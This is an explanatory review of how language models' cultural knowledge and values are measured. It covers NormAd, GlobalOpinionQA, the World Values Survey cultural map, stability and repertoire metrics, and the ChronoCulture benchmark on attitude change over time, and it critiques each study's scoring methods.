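The applicability question works only if the answer doesn't depend on whether the behaviour is good or bad. The rule about leaving food on the plate applies to Michael, who breaks it, just as much as to a guest who follows it. A model should therefore answer "does not apply" equally often for stories about breaking a rule and stories about following one.

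The two commercial models passed this check when given the rule, with differences of less than one percentage point. The five small models answered "does not apply" more often when the character broke the rule, by 38 points on average and by 56 points for Gemma-4B. They seem to have judged the rule irrelevant because they judged the action wrong, so their applicability scores partly measure whether the character followed the rule.

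When Gemma-4B wrote a short explanation before answering, the difference fell from 56 points to 15. Singh and colleagues think the small models may have trouble representing the two ideas separately, though they call this only suggestive. A simpler possibility is that the models misread the question, which asked whether a rule "bears on" an action. The difference also varied a lot with the wording, which fits that explanation. With only two commercial models in the comparison, the audit can't show whether size, training or something else matters most.

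When the small models saw only a country, the difference between the two kinds of story almost disappeared. This was because most of them answered "does not apply" to nearly everything, so it isn't a sign of improvement.

### The corrected release

Rao and colleagues originally reported 2,633 stories, 815 of them neutral. They later published a corrected release with 797 neutral stories, which is the version used in the audit. According to Singh and colleagues, the corrected release names a different country for all 797 and has new text for 219 of them. For instance, Maria's story was written for Austria, but the corrected release shows Peru. The other 1,818 stories kept their countries and gold answers.

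The correction also introduced a small problem. A search for telltale phrases found that 10 of the 219 new stories reveal whether the behaviour is acceptable, compared with one of the old versions. Removing those stories barely changed the results. The larger problem is that the country-level questions still don't include the rule behind a neutral label.

Scores from the two releases aren't directly comparable. When a model is given the rule, the new and deleted stories could change its score by about nine points at most. When it is given only the country, the questions for all the neutral stories have changed, so its score could in theory move by about 30 points without any change in the model. The actual difference is probably much smaller, but nobody can work it out from a published average.

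In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) used NormAd to test whether models judge etiquette better after debating each other. They report that always answering "neither" would score 31.0%, which matches the original count of 815 neutral stories in 2,633. Gemma-2-27B scored 55.8% without the local rule and 79.2% with it. Ki and colleagues took gains like this as evidence that cultural context improves a model's cultural alignment. Some of the gain probably came from stories that could not be identified as neutral without the rule.

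Their main finding, that debate usually helps, is safer because they showed the models the rule in all those tests and compared debating models with single models on the same stories. Anyone who has kept a model's answers to individual stories can also recalculate its score on the 1,818 stories that didn't change between the two releases. That would make results from the two releases comparable, but would leave out applicability.

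### Which facts the judge needs

Even the stories with sound labels leave out facts that could matter. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes appropriate behaviour as depending on the immediate situation, the people's identities and roles, and the wider culture. NormAd mainly varies the culture. Rao and colleagues told GPT-4 to leave nationality and cultural background out of the stories, so that models would have to rely on the context supplied with each story. Michael and Tom could be Egyptians, or two Americans living in Cairo who have never heard of the custom. Michael could be an old friend who eats there every week. An Egyptian might judge the empty plate differently in each case, but NormAd has one gold answer for the story.

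A benchmark's makers should therefore decide which facts the judge will have, put them in the item, and check that the gold answer follows from them. Some newer projects do part of this. *CRISP* (2026) checks whether each scenario contains enough concrete evidence for the intended cultural judgement without giving the norm away. *CURE* (2025) reuses NormAd but also asks for a written explanation and scores how well it covers the relevant norm. A model that marked Michael's empty plate as unacceptable and gave greed as the reason would get the right label, but its explanation would show that it had missed the custom.

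This check is still needed when models are asked directly whether a norm applies. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 21 models could distinguish universal norms from those of a particular culture. When models had to label each norm as universal or cultural, their usual mistake was to call universal norms cultural, which GPT-4.1 did 70% of the time. When they judged one country at a time, their main mistake was linking local norms to the wrong country, which happened with up to 33% of them.

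But some of those answers may have been correct. Liang and colleagues cite the rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice as an example of Chinese etiquette, though the same rule applies in Japan. If the question also listed Japan, a model that assigned the norm to Japan would lose the point.

People from the country concerned can test whether an item contains enough information. Rao and colleagues gave stories with a value and a country to three graduate students from each of China, India and South Korea. The students' majority answers matched about 92% of the gold answers, and they did about as well on the neutral stories. This suggests that people can often recognise a neutral story from the value, and that missing information doesn't fully explain the models' failures at that level, though the sample had only 12 stories per country. Neither Rao and colleagues nor the audit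 tested people with only the country. If Peruvians who saw only "Peru" judged Maria's visit perfectly acceptable, the gold answer would need to change.

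## Opinion surveys used to test a model's values

NormAd has one gold answer per story, which works only if most people in a country agree about the behaviour. That agreement is often missing on political and moral questions, so researchers take the gold answer from an opinion survey instead. This gold answer is a response distribution, meaning the share of a population that chose each option. Researchers ask a language model the same questions and measure how close its answers are to each country's. Many claims that a model has "Western values" are based on such scores.

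### The World Values Survey and its map

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and trust in seven completed waves since 1981. An eighth began in January 2024 and was planned to last until 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page. Interviewers usually visit people at home. According to WVS Indonesia, each sample is drawn from adults aged 18 and over and must represent at least 95% of the country's population. The latest completed wave has more than 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, including those from its sister survey, the European Values Study, according to that study's *new dataset versions* notice.

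A typical minimum for an opinion survey is 1,200 interviews per country. If opinion is evenly split, a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. The survey also supplies weights, which correct for groups with too many or too few interviews. Suppose the east of a country has 20% of the adults but half of the interviews, and 60% of easterners agree with a statement compared with 40% of westerners. A benchmark that ignores the weights would wrongly use the raw result of 50% as its gold answer, instead of the weighted result of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44%.

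The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to map the world's cultures on two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional values, which give religion a large role, to secular-rational values, and the other runs from survival values to self-expression values. The Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page explains self-expression values as quality of life, trust and self-realisation.

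A country's position depends on ten questions, including how important God is, whether abortion can be justified and whether most people can be trusted. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, set out the calculation. They standardise each country's average answers and apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that best spreads the countries out (PC1) and then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first (PC2). The coordinates are

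x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A model that answers the ten questions gets coordinates in the same way. Two models can get the same coordinates despite quite different answers, because the map reduces ten numbers to two.

### How GlobalOpinionQA scores a model

Another approach keeps every question separate. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. They compared the probability a model gives each option with the share of each country's respondents who chose it.

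Let *P* be the model's distribution, *Q* the country's and *M* the average of the two. The similarity on one question is

1 − √( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

The square root is called the Jensen–Shannon distance. With logarithms to base 2, a similarity of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they have no option in common. A country's score is the average over all questions.

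One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested, an early one from Anthropic, gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. The survey figures were 41.2% in the United States and 83.08% in Russia. Treating all other replies as a single option gives these similarities:

| Pair | Shares choosing "a strong economy" | Similarity |
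|---|---|---|
| Model and United States | 1% and 41% | 0.55 |
| Model and Russia | 1% and 83% | 0.22 |
| United States and Russia | 41% and 83% | 0.63 |

The model is closer to Americans than to Russians, but on this question Americans are closer to Russians than to the model. A model can therefore be more similar to the United States than to any other country without being similar to it.

The formula also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "agree strongly", a model that always answers "agree" scores zero, the same as one that always answers "disagree strongly".

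Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers most similar to those of people who speak that language. Adding "How would someone from Russia respond to this question?" made its answers most similar to Russia's overall, but the model sometimes exaggerated Russian views. For example, about 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, and 42% said it is acceptable. Answering as a Russian, the model put 74% on "unacceptable" and 0.5% on "acceptable".

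### Opinions, knowledge and service

When a model's survey answers are very similar to those of Russian respondents, people interpret the similarity in different ways. It may mean that the model expresses opinions common in Russia, that it knows what Russians think, or that it would serve Russians well, but none of these implies the others.

A model whose own answers favour democracy could still correctly estimate that 83% of Russians chose the economy. To test this ability, a researcher should ask what share of Russians would choose each option. Asking "How would someone from Russia respond?" works poorly because the best guess about one person is the majority's answer. A model that always gives that answer scores only 0.70 on the democracy question, even though it is the best answer to the question asked.

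A model can score well without knowing a country's values. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models answered on behalf of many countries, their answers for all the countries were close together, near the middle of almost every cultural dimension. Such a model will seem well aligned with any country whose values are average.

A model can also match a population's opinions without matching those of the person using it. If a model copied the Russian split exactly, it would score a perfect 1, but its answer would agree with that of a randomly chosen Russian only 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). The model that always chose the economy would score 0.70 but agree with 83% of Russians. Agreement is also only a small part of serving users well, since someone who wants help with a pension form needs correct information about the pension rules, however the model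 answers questions about democracy.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict how each of 1,000 real World Values Survey respondents answered 55 questions, with and without a profile giving the person's age, education, occupation and similar facts. For five of the models, the profile raised the average correlation between predicted and real answers by 0.03 to 0.27. But the predictions also moved towards the typical answers of the person's group. The shift was strongest in Qwen2.5-72B, whose predictions were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were in 83% of cases. Answers from another person drawn from the same group would be closer in about 50% of cases.

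Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping. The word seems a little harsh, since a profile lists only the groups a person belongs to. A statistician given the same profile would also predict the group's typical answers and score 100% on this measure.

The second experiment replaced the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments in which the same facts came up gradually. GPT-5.1 seemed to stereotype less, as its rate fell from 81% to 32%, but its answers were no closer to individuals' real answers. The correlation between the two fell from 0.61 to between 0.54 and 0.57, slightly below the 0.58 the model achieved with no information at all.

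### Testing the assumptions

All these readings assume the model has something stable to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested that assumption and two others on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They called them stability (harmless changes to the test don't change the result), extrapolability (alignment on a few issues predicts alignment on others) and steerability (a prompt can make a model represent a given culture).

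To test stability, they used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format, either by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts were often larger than 0.114, their figure for how much countries differ from one another. Errors of that size make a test of whether a model resembles Japan or Brazil unreliable.

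Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences in a task that doesn't mention values. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters in pairs with opposite slants on six cultural dimensions, such as individualist versus collectivist. The models then judged 100 pairs per dimension as if screening job applicants, under several versions of the instructions. The effect sizes in this table can be compared within a row but not always between rows, because the study used one measure for changes with two versions and another for changes with three.

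| What changed | Smallest and largest effect | Dimensions with p < 0.01, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.025 to 0.168 | 3 |
| Rating scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.031 to 0.088 | 4 |
| Role: hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 to 0.367 | 3 |
| Giving reasons before the rating, or not | 0.015 to 0.770 | 3 |

Just over half of the 24 tests reached that level of significance, so the models weren't unstable everywhere. Some of the changes might also justify a different answer. A career coach and a hiring manager could reasonably want different things from a letter, and a model that thinks before answering may answer better. Reversing the options gives the clearest evidence of instability, because no view about culture should depend on which answer comes first.

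The test of extrapolation is weaker evidence against models in particular. Khan and colleagues had the models answer a 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on only one or two of the six dimensions resembled the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the result is a good reason not to judge any culture by one or two dimensions, whether people or models answer the survey. Each model also answered for only 13 of the countries, so differences between models were mixed up with differences between countries.

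To test steerability, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer as people from 15 countries and measured how far the models' answers were from the human ones. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and humans was 6.14 times the distance between one country and another. With a prompt that software had optimised on half of the questions, the ratio was 1.94. They concluded that people in other countries are a better guide to a country's views than a model told to imitate it.

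That conclusion depends on what the models were supposed to imitate. The comparison is between a model's single choice on each question and a national average. Suppose a country splits 25–40–25–10 across four options. A single citizen's answer would typically be about 0.31 from the national average on the 0-to-1 scale. If two countries typically differ by 0.114, a real citizen would get a ratio of about 2.7, worse than the optimised prompt's.

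The 6.14 is too large to explain in this way. It would put the models about 0.70 from the human averages, near the wrong end of the scale on most questions. Confusion about the scale or a tendency to take extreme positions could produce that gap. The figure fell sharply with a better prompt, which suggests that the original prompt caused much of the problem.

In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues revisited a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The original test forced the model to choose which lives to save. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they used a scale with no neutral point, but when they added the option "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

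This limits what the finding supports. The forced choices are relevant to a system that must allocate scarce help, but they are little evidence about one that is free to decline. They could still be meaningful, since a person might also tick "no preference" out of politeness and still lean one way when pressed.

### A replication on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad repeated this kind of check on the Inglehart–Welzel map. In 2024, Tao and colleagues had found that five GPT models fell near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries on this map. Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They varied the random seed (which changes the outcome when a model samples its words), the description of the respondent and the tone of the prompt, which was neutral, friendly or combative.

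For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation. The first two measure how much one model's answers vary with the seed and the prompt, and the third measures how much the models' average answers differ from one another. In 49 of 117 cases (42%), the ratio was above 1, which means that one model's answers varied more than the models' averages differed. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is as far apart as some countries are.

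The broad finding of Tao and colleagues still held. All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including four from China, were in the self-expression half of the map, and GPT-4o's position was close to the earlier average for GPT models. It is therefore fairly safe to say that models asked in English lean towards self-expression values, but not that a particular model is closer to Sweden than to Canada.

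The 42% figure needs careful interpretation because the "signal" is the difference between models. If every model had the same values, the noise-to-signal ratio would be high even for a precise test. The ratio therefore shows how well the questions distinguish models from one another, not how well they distinguish models from countries. Adding the two standard deviations also gives a higher noise estimate than the usual method for independent errors, which adds the variances and takes the square root. If each standard deviation is 0.6 and the signal is 1, adding them gives a ratio of 1.2, while the usual method gives 0.85.

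Nguyen and Ahmad stress that a steady answer isn't necessarily meaningful either. GPT-4o-mini was among the steadiest models, with a median ratio of zero, but its position was about three units from that of GPT-4o, which comes from the same developer and answered the same prompts. Its steadiness doesn't show which position, if either, represents a culture.

Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place two models because the models refused to answer some of the questions that separate countries most clearly. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified, and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad left both positions blank because scoring a refusal as the middle of the scale would attribute to the model an opinion it never expressed. As developers train models to stay out of moral controversies, more models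 may become impossible to place.

### When changing answers may be a skill

*Repertoires, Not Scores*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that shifting answers, which Khan and colleagues treat as a fault, may be a sign of competence. Many sociologists now think of culture more as a repertoire, a stock of habits and arguments that people use as the situation requires, than as a set of fixed values. Someone who praises frankness among friends and tact at work isn't being inconsistent. A benchmark that rewards giving the same answer everywhere would penalise the skill of adapting to the situation.

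The paper proposes two measures. Persistence is the ratio of how much a model's answers shift between meaningfully different situations to how much they shift after trivial changes. Repertoire alignment compares the model's answers in each situation with those of people in the same situation.

Suppose that a test asks how to request a favour, and that 35% of people in some country would ask indirectly with a friend and 75% with a manager. Four imaginary models show what each measure can detect:

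| Model | Indirect with a friend | Indirect with a manager | Shift when options are reordered | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts well | 30% | 70% | 10 points | 4 |
| Adapts backwards | 70% | 30% | 10 points | 4 |
| Varies at random | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1 |
| Never changes | 50% | 50% | 0 points | undefined |

Persistence separates the first model from the third but not from the second, which is blunt with its manager and tactful with its friends. Repertoire alignment separates the first model from the second, because the second model's answers are far from people's in both situations.

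Alignment alone can also mislead. If people split evenly in some situation, a model that always picks the first option will match them perfectly once a researcher averages over both orders of the options. Only the large shift in its answers after reordering would show that it has no view about the situation. Together, the two measures separate adaptation from noise in these simple cases.

Researchers must first decide which changes are trivial. Reversing the answer options surely is, so the repertoire argument can't justify the instability that Khan and colleagues found when they reversed them. A combative tone is harder to classify, since people also answer a hostile interviewer differently. The fairest solution would be to make the same changes with human respondents and measure how much their answers shift.

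The measures also need human answers for each situation, but the World Values Survey records only what people tell an interviewer. With 200 respondents per situation, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Five situations would require 1,000 respondents per country, nearly as many as a full national sample, and might cover only a handful of questions.

### Whether a human questionnaire works on a model

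Even if a model's answers are perfectly consistent, they might not measure what they measure in people. Sühr and colleagues tested this with a standard personality questionnaire. One item asks whether the respondent is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness (how strongly answers depend on that trait) was 0.60, so the trait explained 0.60² = 36% of the variation in answers. When GPT-4 filled in the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only 6%. This item therefore lacks measurement invariance between people and the model.

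The comparison is imperfect because the human answers came from 470 different people, while the model answers came from repeated runs of one model, so most of the variation in the model's answers may be random. Giving the model different personas would be closer to sampling a population, but Sühr and colleagues report that this didn't produce invariance either. Their evidence covers personality and a model from 2023, so it is more a reason for caution about value surveys than a finding about them.

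A model can get human-like scores on a personality questionnaire by accident. These questionnaires include reversed statements to catch people who agree with everything. A model that always answers "agree a little" gets 4 out of 5 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Human averages in one large study ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would seem to have a normal personality even though it gave the same answer to statements and their opposites.

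Another position paper, *Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs* (2026), objects that many tests of how people form concepts come from narrow, mostly Western groups. There is no reason to expect a model trained on text from all over the world to match these groups, and a mismatch isn't evidence of poor understanding. National surveys avoid part of this problem because they sample many populations, though each population answers much the same questionnaire.

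The paper also contrasts models' changeable answers with the stable mental structures that the tests were designed to measure in people. *Repertoires, Not Scores* starts from nearly the opposite view of people, at least of their values. Human answers to the same questions in varied situations would help settle which view is right, but very few cultural benchmarks include them.

### Judging what models write

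Researchers can look for a model's values in its open-ended writing instead of its questionnaire answers, as in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the scorer has to recognise culture in a text, and names and wording can be misleading.

In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such cues matter. They audited 89,253 outputs from 12 models in English, French and Chinese, including stories and news reports about 18 occupations. Software picked out 4,562 cultural markers, such as "Quartier Latin", "coq au vin" and the Moon Festival. An automated judge rated them as most relevant to the culture linked to the text's language, which seems like good evidence of cultural grounding.

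Feng and colleagues then trained a classifier to guess the original language from each marker alone. Chance would be 33.3%.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original marker | 99.1% |
| English translation | 72.1% |
| English translation with names masked | 55.8% |

About two-thirds of the classifier's advantage over chance disappeared. The first drop is unsurprising, since Chinese characters are easy to tell from French words. The second is harder to interpret, because a name can be part of the culture. A story set in a real Beijing neighbourhood may draw heavily on local knowledge, but masking treats it the same as a story that renames its hero from Tom to Li and may use no local knowledge.

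Removing obvious cues works better in some languages than in others. In another part of the audit, Feng and colleagues deleted names and gendered words from the stories and had a classifier guess the main character's gender. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier's score fell from almost 1 to 0.63 in English, but only to 0.99 in French, where adjectives and participles still reveal the gender. An auditor comparing the cleaned texts could mistake a rule of French grammar for a difference in how the models portray men and women.

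The cultural markers came from only 6.6% of the stories and news reports, and Feng and colleagues translated them one at a time, without the surrounding plot. A story could reflect French ideas about work or family without containing any of the markers. The audit also has no comparison with human writing. If the same masking lowered accuracy as much on stories by French, Chinese and American authors, the drop to 55.8% would reflect how fiction uses names and wouldn't count against the models.

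## ChronoCulture: attitudes that change between surveys

The tests of a model's values described so far compare the model with one round of a survey. The benchmark *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether models know how a country's attitudes have changed or only roughly what they are. Each of its 10,360 items pairs two surveys in which people in the same country answered the same question in different years, and the model has to estimate the answers for both.

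The pairs cover 408 questions, 72 countries and the years 1985 to 2022. They come from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which asks about one topic a year, such as religion or work, and returns to each topic about once a decade. Saha and colleagues kept only questions whose answer options have a natural order and stayed the same, and paired each country's oldest survey with its newest.

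One item asks whether people worry too much about the environment and too little about jobs and prices. In France, 46.5% agreed in 2010 and 17.4% in 2020. The model gets two separate prompts that differ only in the year, and it gives a percentage for every option. These prompts therefore test a model's knowledge of public opinion, not the opinions it expresses.

### Measuring how far opinion moved

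ChronoCulture uses the normalised Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answer options into account, unlike GlobalOpinionQA's similarity score. The distance is the smallest average number of steps respondents would have to move along the answer scale to turn one year's distribution of answers into the other's, divided by the length of the scale in steps. It is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if everyone moved from one end to the other. If everyone moved from "agree strongly" to "agree" on a four-point scale, it would be 1/3.

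For *K* evenly spaced options, the formula is

W = Σ |F_old(j) − F_new(j)| / (K − 1)

where *F(j)* is the share of people who chose option *j* or an earlier one, and the sum runs over all options but the last. This table works it out for a question put to Bangladeshis about whether army rule is a good way to govern the country:

| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Difference |
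|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | | | |

The differences add up to 75.6 percentage points, or 0.756, and dividing by three steps gives 0.25. Approval of army rule rose from 7% to 39%, but "very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a benchmark that used the most common answer as its gold answer would show no change.

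The most common answer can also change when the overall distribution of answers barely does. When Americans rated the conflict between the unemployed and people with jobs, their most common answer was "not very strong" in 1987 and "strong" in 1992. The distance between the two years' distributions was only 0.024, but that was enough to change the most common answer because the two answers had been close to a tie.

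Saha and colleagues call a pair stable if the distance is at most 0.03 and shifted otherwise. The most common answer is the same in both years for 68.2% of the shifted pairs and different for 8.5% of the stable pairs. Small shifts may partly explain the first figure, since 71% of the shifted pairs moved by less than 0.10. But the Bangladeshi example shows that the most common answer can stay the same even after a very large change.

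### What six models predicted

The six models included GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. A model that lacks information about Bangladesh will also fail to predict how attitudes there changed, so Saha and colleagues first asked each model for predictions without specifying a year. They kept the 75% of question–country pairs where this undated prediction came closest to at least one survey, which left 7,767 pairs per model.

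A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the survey result. The last column of this table shows how a model would have done if it had given its undated prediction for both years. The ranges run from the worst model to the best.

| Change between surveys | Pairs in the benchmark | Both predictions accurate | Both accurate with the undated prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (up to 0.03) | 2,607 | 54–80% | 64–88% |
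| Moderate (0.03 to 0.10) | 5,535 | 44–66% | 48–68% |
| Strong (0.10 to 0.20) | 1,828 | 23–37% | 16–25% |
| Very strong (0.20 or more) | 390 | 10–20% | 0% |

Accuracy falls steeply as the change in attitudes grows, partly because of the scoring rule. If two surveys are more than 0.20 apart, no single prediction can be within 0.10 of both, so a model that gives the same prediction for both years will score zero. The models scored above zero on very strong shifts, so their predictions do reflect large changes to some extent. Where attitudes changed little, the models would have scored higher by giving the same prediction for both years.

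In 80% to 87% of shifted pairs, both of a model's predictions were closest to the same year's data. Each prediction was closest to its own year's data in only 9% to 15%. Saha and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' picture of a country is largely static. That is probably right, but this measure exaggerates the problem. Suppose support for a policy rose from 40% to 45%, and a model predicts a rise from 50% to 55%. The model predicts the size of the change exactly, yet both predictions are closer to 45% than to 40%. When the real change is small, as it usually is, a fixed error in one direction is enough to put a pair in the "same year" group.

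A better measure is the size of the predicted change divided by the size of the real one. The models predicted no change in 10% to 56% of shifted pairs, depending on the model and the size of the shift. For the rest, Saha and colleagues calculated each model's median ratio, which ranged across the six models from 60% to 95% for moderate shifts, from 38% to 50% for strong ones and from 26% to 40% for very strong ones. The models usually got the direction of the largest shifts right.

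A forecaster can underestimate large changes out of caution rather than ignorance. One who thinks that opinion either stayed the same or moved by 0.20, with equal odds, might sensibly predict a move of 0.10, which is only half of the change if it happened. Such a forecaster would also predict some change where there was none, as the models did in 30% to 36% of stable pairs. But caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When identical predictions are included, the median share of the change captured is below half for every model, even for moderate shifts, and a cautious forecaster would seldom give exactly the same answer for two years decades apart.

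Telling a model which year to consider made little difference on average. It improved 20% to 44% of predictions and worsened about as many. But when attitudes had shifted very strongly, naming the older year brought predictions 0.03 to 0.05 closer to that year's survey. Naming the newer year hardly helped.

When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the closest match to the models' predictions in only 46% to 48% of cases. This doesn't mean that the models reflect older attitudes. When a question had exactly two surveys, Llama's undated prediction was closer to the newer one 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so its predictions have little to do with any particular year.

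### Politics and countries outside the West

Models were least accurate at predicting changes in political and economic attitudes. For strong and very strong shifts, both predictions were accurate in 17% of pairs on democracy and political engagement, compared with 40% on family. The models got the direction right in about half of the pairs on democracy, no better than guessing, but in 94% of those on family. A likely reason is that views on democracy change with local events, whereas attitudes to family life have moved the same way in many countries, so a model can often get the direction right by predicting that people became more liberal.

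In the World Values Survey data, models were about equally accurate for stable attitudes in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa (71% to 73%). For large shifts, regional accuracy was as follows:

- 35% in Western countries
- 29% in Latin America
- 28% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia
- 21% in East Asia
- 19% in sub-Saharan Africa
- 16% in South and Southeast Asia, and in the Middle East and North Africa

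A test based on a single survey could therefore miss a regional gap that appears only when attitudes change. The gap is much smaller in the ISSP data, where the figures are 30% for Western countries and 23% to 29% elsewhere. The large shifts in the Middle East and North Africa were also somewhat bigger than those in the West, which makes them harder to predict.

The results depend on how Saha and colleagues prompted the models. The models had to reply with percentages only, in no more than 120 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they couldn't reason about a country's recent history first. Rewording the instructions changed Llama's predictions by 0.06 to 0.07 on average, more than many of the moderate shifts, although the main patterns remained. A model might do better if it saw both years in one prompt or had time to reason.

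### Movement on the cultural map

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, studied the same problem with newer models and the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by how secular they are and how much they value self-expression. They followed 40 countries through three or four rounds of the World Values Survey, from about 1999 to 2023. They asked each model to estimate the answers to the map's ten questions, with and without a year in the prompt, and averaged ten runs of each prompt.

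Countries on this map are on average 0.40 units from the centre, and the models' average errors were well below that. The next table gives each model's error, how often its undated answer best matched the newest survey, how far back the best-matching survey was on average, and how much of the real movement the model captured in the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction.

| Model | Average error | Newest survey closest | Average lag | Movement captured |
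|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | 57% | 4.5 years | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 36% | 7.0 years | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 42% | 6.0 years | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | 57% | 4.7 years | 68% |

Choosing one of a country's surveys at random would also produce a lag, because no choice can be later than the newest survey. It would match the newest survey 30% of the time and lag by about 1.2 surveys on average. Claude matched the newest survey 36% of the time and lagged by an average of 0.97 surveys, so its seven-year lag is weak evidence that it represents countries as they were seven years earlier. Gemini and Qwen matched the newest survey far more often than chance would predict.

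The shortfall in movement is better evidence because it agrees with the ChronoCulture results even though the models and the measure are different. The models also moved the four most stable countries by 0.11 to 0.17 units, compared with 0.10 in the survey, but four countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

### Whether models know when change happened

Most of the 40 countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the general direction right by predicting this shift for every country, without knowing anything about each country's history. Daryani and colleagues used a shuffling test to detect this.

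Suppose a country became more secular between its first and second surveys, then moved towards self-expression between its second and third. On the map, it went up and then right. Now compare two imaginary models:

- Model A also goes up and then right. Its steps match the real ones perfectly, for an average similarity of 1. If the researcher swaps its two steps, each is at a right angle to the real one and the similarity falls to 0.
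- Model B goes diagonally both times. Each step is 45 degrees off, which gives a similarity of 0.71. Swapping the steps changes nothing.

The timing signal is the similarity in the true order minus the average similarity after shuffling. Model B's signal is zero because it reproduces the direction of the country's change in attitudes but not the timing.

Gemini's signal (0.12) and Claude's (0.09) were statistically distinguishable from zero, though Claude's only barely. GPT-5.5 (0.05) and Qwen (0.003) had no clear signal. Qwen captured more of the change than any other model in countries where attitudes moved steadily, so it seems to apply the general trend more strongly without having more information about each country's history.

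The test has limited power because 26 of the countries had only three surveys, which leaves two steps between surveys and only one way to swap them. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, GPT-5.5 also had a small but significant signal. Even a perfect model would score zero for a country whose attitudes moved in a straight line, so a low signal partly reflects how the countries changed.

Reversals are a harder test because they run against the general trend. Attitudes reversed sharply in six countries: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. With four models, that gave 24 cases. The models reversed sharply at the right survey in seven of them, but only four of those shifts were at least half as large as the real ones. For Zimbabwe, for example, Claude's answers reversed at the right time but moved only 19% as far as real attitudes did.

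Some of these reversals could be errors in the data. In a country with three surveys, such as Indonesia or Zimbabwe, one unusual sample in the middle would look like a reversal. Daryani and colleagues checked the six countries on a second index of values and found that they changed direction on that index too. But both indexes depend on the same interviews, so an unusual sample would affect both.

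### Why the latest survey often fits best

An earlier study seems to give a more favourable result. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with the last three completed rounds of the World Values Survey, using 75 questions common to all three. They scored alignment as 1 minus the normalised Wasserstein distance. Both models' answers were closest to the most recent round.

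Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. The people whose feedback developers use to train models have today's opinions, and social media has produced far more text about recent years than about earlier ones. Both are plausible, but the study didn't test either.

This finding conflicts less with the later ones than it appears to. Daryani and colleagues also found that the newest survey fit best when they averaged the distances over all countries, though it was the closest match for only 36% to 57% of individual countries. Liu and colleagues compared only a small group of countries that the models already matched fairly well.

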